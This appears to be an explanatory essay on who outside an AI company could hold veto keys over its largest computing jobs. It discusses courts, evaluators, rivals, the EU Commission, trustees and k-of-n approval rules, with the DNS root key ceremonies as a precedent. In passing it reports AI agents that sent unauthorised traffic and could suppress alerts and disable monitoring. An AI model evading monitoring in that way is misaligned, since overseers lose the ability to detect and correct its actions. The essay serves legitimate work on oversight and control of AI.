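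A legislature could instead make judges keyholders by requiring a company to get something like a search warrant for its largest computing jobs. A duty judge can decide an urgent application within hours, but judges usually hear only from the applicant in these cases. The US court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance has approved the great majority of applications, though its defenders say officials often withdraw or correct weak ones first. A court reviewing computing jobs would still need someone with technical knowledge to argue against the company.

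Capturing the courts would generally take longer than replacing a company's officers, because many judges serve long or lifetime terms. But courts rely on others to carry out their orders, including any order to switch off chips. Nixon obeyed the Supreme Court in 1974, though a leader who was about to control the police or the army might not.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to match it. This would give evaluators some of the information that other outsiders lack. An evaluator who works beside the engineers can question them and see internal systems, while a regulator might receive a summary months later.

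Someone with access may still not understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's own engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The records may also be unreliable. In his lawsuit, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

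The September promises concerned access, which gives an evaluator no authority to stop a job. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that they had found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. An evaluator could warn the board or, if the contract allowed it, the public, but someone else would then have to act.

#### What a contract would have to add

A contract could make an evaluator a keyholder by giving it a right to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short published list of actions that an outside supervisor could halt. The list would include large training runs, the release of any model above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The third item might cover part of a political operation, since the agents would probably need to contact the outside world.

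Under the proposal, pay would come from a common fund that all participating companies contribute to. An independent body, which does not yet exist, would manage the fund. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a deadline at each stage. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body could extend it, and the company would have a fast right of appeal.

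These rules would make the supervisor much harder to influence, but the company could still withdraw from the contract. A notice period of, say, a year might help, because a leader would have to either wait or openly break the agreement. Even then, enforcing the contract would require a physical lock or a quick court order.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a useful precedent from banking, the New York clearing house, an association of banks that policed its own members before the Federal Reserve existed. It inspected members when rumours spread and could expel any that failed. The members had agreed to this, and the threat of expulsion worked because membership was valuable. A group of AI companies would need a similar threat, such as losing insurance or access to shared services. Some of the proposed stops would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that the first to join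 would not fall behind the rest.

Evaluators can also lose their independence gradually. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both collapsed. People who can evaluate frontier models often come from AI companies or hope to work for one. The proposal therefore gives supervisors fixed terms and requires them to wait before taking a job at the company.

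State certification would give auditors more standing. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed having the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed a state register of AI auditors. These measures could help establish who counts as a competent auditor and give companies a reason to want one, but a certificate would become a key only if the company could not start the job without it.

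### Rival developers

Another AI company would understand a request for compute better than most officials would. It also has an obvious reason to stop a competitor from seizing power. But rivals currently have no authority over one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow only its own work.

A rival company with a key would have commercial reasons to misuse it. It could refuse a valuable training run to protect its own lead, or learn trade secrets while reviewing the request. If companies held keys to one another's computing jobs, the threat of retaliation might discourage unfair refusals. But it might also lead each company to approve whatever the others wanted, in return for the same treatment.

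Rivals can still check each other when the arrangement is narrow enough. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The inspectors could visit specified places, but their job was not to approve the other side's plans. AI companies could similarly verify that a competitor had disclosed its largest computing jobs, while leaving the decision about each job to someone else.

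Some competitors have ties to each other. Google develops its own frontier models, but it also supplies Anthropic and owns a large stake in it. Google would lose influence if Anthropic's leaders seized power alone, but might gain if they included Google. Davidson and colleagues want several independent AI projects to survive so that none gains an overwhelming advantage. Competition between projects can restrain a leader even if no company has a key to another's chips.

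### The European Commission and other foreign bodies

A foreign body has an advantage because a US president cannot dismiss its officials. The leading candidate is the European Commission, which supervises *general-purpose models*, those that can perform many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or of learning that it will.

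The Act gave the Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, they mostly concern models that a company places on the European market. A leader planning a power grab might keep the best model inside an American company and never sell it in Europe. Whether the law covers internal use is arguable. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public release. But a law that covers internal use may not require approval for each job.

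The European Commission's main threat is to exclude a company from the EU market. That should influence a company that wants revenue, but it might not deter someone who expects to control a government within months. The US government could also pressure the Commission by linking AI enforcement to trade or defence.

International bodies have even less power to stop a job. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The panel warned that containing the incident did not show that people could control more capable systems. It can inform governments but cannot order a company to stop.

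Davidson and colleagues cite an older example of countries sharing decisions about a dangerous technology. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain agreed to their use against Japan in July 1945. In 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted, when it wanted the much stronger United States to keep cooperating. A government can therefore accept a foreign keyholder, but the arrangement may last only as long as the weaker country is able to insist on it.

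A foreign keyholder would also have its own interests. It might refuse a harmless job to slow a competing economy, or support a plot that promised it a favourable alliance. An international panel could make either abuse harder, but it would probably take longer to decide.

### Trustees from civil society

Trustees from universities, charities or professional bodies might hold a key on the public's behalf. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation are the closest existing examples, though neither the trustees nor the Foundation's directors routinely approve individual uses of compute.

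The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee may have power over more than releases. The California agreement calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and the committee's responsibilities include practices for developing models as well as deploying them. If the contract defines that right broadly, the committee might be able to block some internal work. The wording does not make clear whether that would include an ordinary-looking task for existing models.

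The committee's chair has some protection because he serves on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may observe all meetings of the company's board and committees, and must receive any additional safety information that the company's directors get. Within a year of the restructuring, OpenAI also had to have a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. Two such directors could raise an alarm, but they might be a small minority on the Foundation's board.

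The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen has called the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business "illusory", because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did use its power when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, which partly counts against Weissman's view, but it soon had to reinstate him.

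Groups with no formal role can only watch and complain. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, has promised to monitor whether the company keeps its commitments and expects the attorneys general to do the same. The coalition is independent of OpenAI, but it relies on the company's disclosures and on officials who are willing to sue.

Trustees would be better protected if they had public funding and staggered fixed terms, and if several bodies chose them. Leadership would then find it hard to fill the group with friends. Expertise would remain a problem, because few people both understand frontier AI and have no connection to the companies. Such connections do not necessarily make people compliant. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined OpenAI's board in 2026 and has publicly warned that OpenAI is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable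 level. But if the same few experts guard every company, they may share friends and blind spots.

### When the government is part of the plot

The most serious objection to external keys is that a government may itself want to seize power. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. In one of their scenarios, a popular president replaces government staff with AI systems that put presidential orders first. A key held by that president's appointees would offer little protection against the president.

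A key is less dangerous than direct control of the chips, because refusing a job does not let the keyholder run a different one. But a government with a key could bargain with refusals, and so help create the concentration of power that the key was meant to prevent. It might approve a company's training run only if the company gave officials exclusive access to the resulting model. It could also approve jobs at a loyal company and block them at its competitors until the loyal company had no serious rival.

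The president and the company's leaders might also be on the same side from the start. A president could offer a chief executive contracts or protection from prosecution in exchange for a loyal AI workforce. The friendly meetings between Trump and AI executives in September 2026 show why a federal official and a chief executive may not make independent decisions. The meetings are not evidence of such a deal, since governments have ordinary reasons to talk to important companies.

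But keeping the government away from the keys would not remove the danger. A president can already privately pressure a company, and a formal refusal at least leaves a record that legislators and courts can examine. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing information about AI systems and their use with executive officials and the legislature, including several representatives from every major party. A key that needed support from both parties would be harder for a president to capture, but the parties might block useful work for political reasons.

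This objection is a good reason not to depend on any one outsider, especially a federal agency. The candidates differ in what they know and in who can put pressure on them. An embedded evaluator may see a suspicious job first but lose access the next day. A state attorney general may hear about it later, but a president who wanted the job to go ahead could not dismiss her. Adding more outsiders also makes it easier for someone to block legitimate work, so how many a company would need is a separate problem.

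## How many outside keys are needed, and where they must be enforced

The company in the earlier example had four inside keyholders and one outside auditor, whose refusal mattered only if the rule required all five approvals. With more outsiders, a company could use a rule that doesn't require every approval. The number of outsiders it needs depends on how many of them might go along with a power grab and how many might be unreachable when honest work needs approval.

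### The composition rule

Suppose again that an action needs approval from k of n keyholders, and that leadership can fill m keys with people who will approve. Let c be the number of outsiders who are complicit, meaning that they would approve a power grab out of ambition or fear, or because someone had deceived them. Leadership then has m + c approvals, so the check holds only while

m + c ≤ k − 1.

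When an action needs approval from k of n keyholders, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Outsiders can therefore block it without inside help only if they hold at least n − k + 1 keys. If they hold exactly that many, one complicit outsider gives leadership the last approval it needs.

Outsiders can also fall ill or stop answering. Let e be the number of external keys and u the number of outsiders who are unavailable. An honest request gets m + e − u approvals, which must be at least k, while k must be at least m + c + 1 to keep leadership out. Together these give

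e ≥ c + u + 1.

A company that wanted to withstand two complicit outsiders and two absent ones would need five outside keys, however many inside keys it had. Each inside key gives leadership one more approval, so the rule must require one more. Inside keys are still useful against a rogue engineer.

### An example with seven keys

In this example, a company has two inside keys and five outside keys. The insiders always approve, and each outsider is complicit with probability 0.1, independently of the others. That probability is again only illustrative.

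Under a 4-of-7 rule, leadership needs at least two of the five outsiders to be complicit. The chance that none is complicit is 0.9⁵, or 0.590, and the chance that exactly one is complicit is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.328. The rule therefore fails about 8.1 per cent of the time.

Under a 5-of-7 rule, leadership needs three:

- exactly three complicit: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00810
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
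- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

These add up to 0.00856, or about 0.9 per cent. One more required approval has cut the risk by a factor of nearly ten.

Now suppose the outsiders are all honest but each is unavailable with probability 0.1. A legitimate job under the 4-of-7 rule needs two outsiders, so it stalls only if at least four are unavailable, about 0.05 per cent of the time. Under the 5-of-7 rule it stalls if at least three are unavailable, about 0.9 per cent of the time.

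| Rule | Outside approvals needed | Chance that a power grab gets through | Chance that honest work stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 4-of-7 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 6-of-7 | 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 7-of-7 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A stalled job costs money but can usually run later, whereas a successful power grab may be permanent. That favours the 5-of-7 rule over the 4-of-7 rule, and may favour an even stricter one.

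### When outsiders share a weakness

These figures hold only if the outsiders decide independently. Five people appointed by the same official, or paid from the same fund, may all give in to the same pressure.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a president gains control over all five outsiders at once. If each outsider's overall probability of being complicit is still 0.1, it is about 0.053 when the president lacks that control. The 5-of-7 rule now fails about 5.1 per cent of the time, six times as often as before, although no outsider is individually more likely to be complicit. A 7-of-7 rule would still fail 5 per cent of the time, because requiring more approvals does almost nothing about a risk that the keyholders share.

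A company can limit this danger by capping how many keys depend on any one appointer, funder or government. The cap has to be k − 1 − m. Under the 5-of-7 rule, that is two keys. A federal regulator and an evaluator that depends on federal grants would already reach the cap for the federal government. If a third outside keyholder also depended on it, a president and a chief executive acting together would have all five required approvals.

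Even with the cap, if leadership has two insiders and two captured outsiders, it needs only one of the other three keyholders. The chance that at least one of them is complicit is 1 − 0.9³, about 27 per cent. Under a 6-of-7 rule, leadership would need two of the three, and the chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

Cryptography cannot make keyholders independent. Some methods split a secret code among several parties so that none of them can use it alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that computing with secrets shared in this way relies on the number of colluding parties staying within a limit, which depends on the method.

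### Where a refusal must take effect

All of this assumes that the job does not run when too few keyholders approve. If the company administers the approval system, its own staff decide whether a refusal has any effect, and the outside keyholders must rely on the company to respect their answer.

The same problem arises in storing digital assets. Companies often keep a master key inside a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that releases or uses the key after enough people have signed. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) calls this device the "enforcement layer". The signatures matter because the device checks them, so whoever administers the device has more power than any one signer.

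Ownership of the hardware raises a similar problem. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* favors locks built into chips over locks in software, because software is easy to modify. A lock in a chip also keeps working whoever owns the chip, but it restrains only the chips that have it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that someone willing to break the rules openly could move the work to unlocked chips. A scheme would therefore have to cover all of a company's large clusters, and someone outside the company would have to confirm that it did.

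Contracts have the same weakness if the company can amend or withdraw from them. Legislation is much firmer, and so is an agreement that neither side can end alone, such as California's with OpenAI. Davidson and colleagues count technically enforced terms of service among the protections that a leader cannot remove alone. That seems right only if people outside the leader's control run the enforcement.

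At a minimum, an outside body would need to control the register of keyholders, the list of uses that require approval and the system that counts the approvals, and to approve any changes to them. Otherwise the company could lower the number of approvals required without removing any outsiders, as Redstone and Black changed their boards' voting rules.

Weaker arrangements still have some use. The 2025 paper distinguishes *enforcement*, in which the chip blocks a forbidden job, from *verification*, in which it produces trustworthy evidence of what it did. With verification, outsiders could learn that a company had broken its promise, and the threat of sanctions might deter most companies. But according to the paper, the people most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to care about sanctions.

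### What engineers have built so far

In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described its proposed shared "start switch" as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. The switch could be adapted from a simpler mechanism, in which each chip carries a digital licence that a regulator renews, and the chip stops or slows down if the licence expires. The paper also warned that attackers, or AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, might exploit any mechanism that can switch off chips remotely. It recommended ordinary legal enforcement alongside technical enforcement.

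Counting approvals is now routine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that threshold signing, in which enough holders of a split key must take part to produce a signature, is the most widely deployed use of shared computation in blockchain systems. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) requires k of n keyholders to sign before software is installed on a robot. The signers could include the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator. The paper describes 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 implementations, each tested against five kinds of simulated attack, a thousand times per attack. The robot's gateway checks each signature separately and then counts the trusted ones.

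Getting AI chips to enforce the count is much harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says research on hardware licences is at an early stage, although modern chips already track many of the quantities a licence might limit. Ansari says the counters in Nvidia's H100 chips were meant for debugging, so they offer weak protection against an uncooperative owner. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If they started at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034.

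Until then, the nearest substitute is a data centre that someone else runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that cloud companies could enforce limits on their customers' use of compute. Regulators would set the rules for those decisions, because a cloud company earns more by granting access. Neither the regulators nor the cloud company's staff would work for the AI company. An AI company with its own data centres would need an outside operator for at least the machines a key is meant to control.

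### The keys to the internet's address system

Since 2010, a k-of-n scheme with outside holders has protected the root key, the master key of the domain name system (DNS). The DNS translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find one another. Digital signatures let computers check that the translations are genuine, and these signatures ultimately depend on the root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key through an affiliate at two secure sites, in Virginia and California.

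About four times a year, people gather at one of these sites for a *key signing ceremony*. Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the system, prepares the request a month or two beforehand, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN's staff then use the root key to sign it in front of outside representatives and auditors. The signatures normally last three months.

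IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root key, sets two thresholds in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Activating the key at either site takes three of that site's seven *cryptographic officers*, so blocking a signature takes five refusals. Seven other people hold shares of a code that protects the backup copies, and recovering that code takes five of them. All of these people must come from separate organisations not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign.

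No insider therefore counts towards either threshold, and the holders are unusually hard to pressure as a group. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists people from 17 countries in the 21 posts, and only three are from the United States. Four of the 21 have served since 2010, and another 12 people are backups.

But the operator has considerable power over these outsiders. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* reports that they apply by submitting statements of interest and that ICANN appoints them. The operator also keeps the register of holders, manages handovers and owns the emergency procedure. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows the operator to proceed when the officers are unavailable, so the officers have no physical veto, whatever the threshold is.

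#### The ceremony of April 2020

The officers lived in different countries so that nobody could easily gather or corrupt them all, but during the pandemic, travel restrictions kept many of them away at the same time. ICANN (2020) noted in its board minutes that the sites were "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster. An internal committee revised the rules on 6 April, and ten days later every director present voted for the contingency plan.

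*Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (Davies, 2020) explained that four outside representatives were sending their credentials to four surrogates near Los Angeles. The surrogates were ICANN staff, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Only seven people attended in person, and the representatives took part remotely. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, to avoid needing another ceremony that year.

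ICANN had an excellent reason for this. Its board expected that, without new signatures, address lookups would start failing around the world in July. ICANN consulted the representatives, streamed the ceremony and kept an outside auditor involved. There is no sign that anyone abused the arrangement, but it required giving the outsiders' credentials to the operator's own employees.

Before the ceremony, Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that people trusted the process because of the outside representatives, and that their absence would hurt that trust. The official in charge replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) that he hoped confidence did not depend solely on them, since anyone could watch and an audit firm checked the process. On this view, the representatives' main role is to witness the process, which they do well.

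The US government had considered a design that would have given outsiders more power. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from 2008, divides the root key itself among several organisations, so no single operator could have signed with that key on its own. This would have increased the risk of failing to sign at all, and that added risk may well be too high for the internet's address system.

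#### How far the precedent applies

The ceremonies show that scattered volunteers can run a k-of-n scheme reliably for many years. But the volunteers approve a predictable technical file and can check in the room that it is the right one. A keyholder for AI compute would have to judge what a job was for, often from the company's own description.

Silence from keyholders should also be handled differently. If nobody signs the root, ordinary people lose access to websites, so the operator needs a way to continue. An AI company loses time and money if nobody approves a training run, so an AI scheme can treat silence as refusal for new training runs and large internal projects. It would need to be more careful with services that hospitals or power companies already rely on, because switching those off could do serious harm.

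### Delay, leaks, deadlock and bargaining

Outside review takes time, but it doesn't always delay the work. A large training run takes months to prepare, and keyholders could examine the plan while engineers were still assembling the data. Under the 5-of-7 rule, the company waits only for the third-fastest outsider, rather than for the slowest as it would under a 7-of-7 rule. Review is harder to fit around urgent repairs to a running system, which might need a short list of actions that engineers can take first and explain afterwards.

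Every outsider who learns about a project could also leak it. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one such leak among five outsiders would be about 10 per cent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that such leaks could help competitors and foreign governments, and speed up the race between developers. It advises limiting what keyholders see, which could mean telling them only whether a job complied with the rules.

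That works for a rule about size, but a keyholder who wants to detect a political plot needs to know more. Parties can in principle compute on data together without showing it to one another, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that a leading system of this kind takes about five minutes to produce each word or word fragment from a small language model. Running a model in a protected area of a chip adds less than 7 per cent overhead, but everyone then has to trust the manufacturer, which leadership might also influence.

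Deputies for the outside keyholders could make deadlock much rarer than in the table. Suppose each deputy is also unavailable with probability 0.1, independently, and votes only when the main keyholder is away. Both would then be unavailable only 1 per cent of the time. Under a 6-of-7 rule, honest work would stall about 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 8.1 per cent, and the chance of a power grab getting through would stay at about 0.05 per cent. Whoever appoints the outsider would also have to choose the deputy, and a pandemic or cyberattack could still make everybody unavailable at once. Someone outside the company should decide when such an emergency exists, because otherwise leadership could declare one.

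Keyholders may also withhold approval to get something in return. Under a 7-of-7 rule, any one of them could hold up a valuable training run until the company hired a friend or funded a favourite cause. Under a 5-of-7 rule, if both insiders approved, three outsiders would have to refuse together. Raising k makes a power grab harder but makes such extortion easier, because fewer keyholders need to take part. Requiring written reasons and letting a court review refusals would help, but would add delay. The cap on keys per appointer also helps, because under the 5-of-7 rule a government with two keys could not block a project by itself.

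### Deciding which uses need approval

A company runs too many jobs for outsiders to examine each one, so somebody has to decide which ones they examine. Most proposals base this on the amount of compute a job uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds that four leave the threshold unspecified. The other four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

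Any fixed limit also goes out of date. Ansari reports that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in five years, which equals the ratio between the loosest and strictest of these limits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing thresholds at least every year. If the company does the reviewing, it gains another way to remove a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company could give a supervisor the power to stop listed actions but write the list so that the power never applies.

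A limit on training would miss a leader who used an existing model, as would the key that Florida requested. Some of the proposals also regulate processing speed, with thresholds ranging from 16 high-end chips to 10¹⁸ operations per second. These limits could catch a large force of AI agents, but they would also catch nearly everything else. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast in which the largest AI company will command 100,000 times the higher threshold by 2030, mostly for ordinary business.

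Approving common uses in advance would reduce the number of requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how authorities could sign a workload as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards, so that locked chips would always accept it. Keyholders could then spend their time on exceptions, such as a new training run or a model without its usual restrictions. The paper says society would need to choose very deliberately who may grant these signatures, because a careless signature could exempt a great deal of work from the keyholders' review.

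Better engineering probably cannot fix one limit of advance approval, which is that a chip can measure how much work it does but not whom the work will help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* observes that malice usually lies in how people use a result rather than in the computation itself.

A workable list must therefore cover the circumstances of a job as well as its size. It might require approval whenever one internal project takes more than a set share of the company's chips, or whenever only a few executives can see the results. Ordinary customers would rarely trigger such a rule. Keyholders would still depend on the company's account of who was using the chips and why, so they would need the right to question engineers and inspect records before approving a job.
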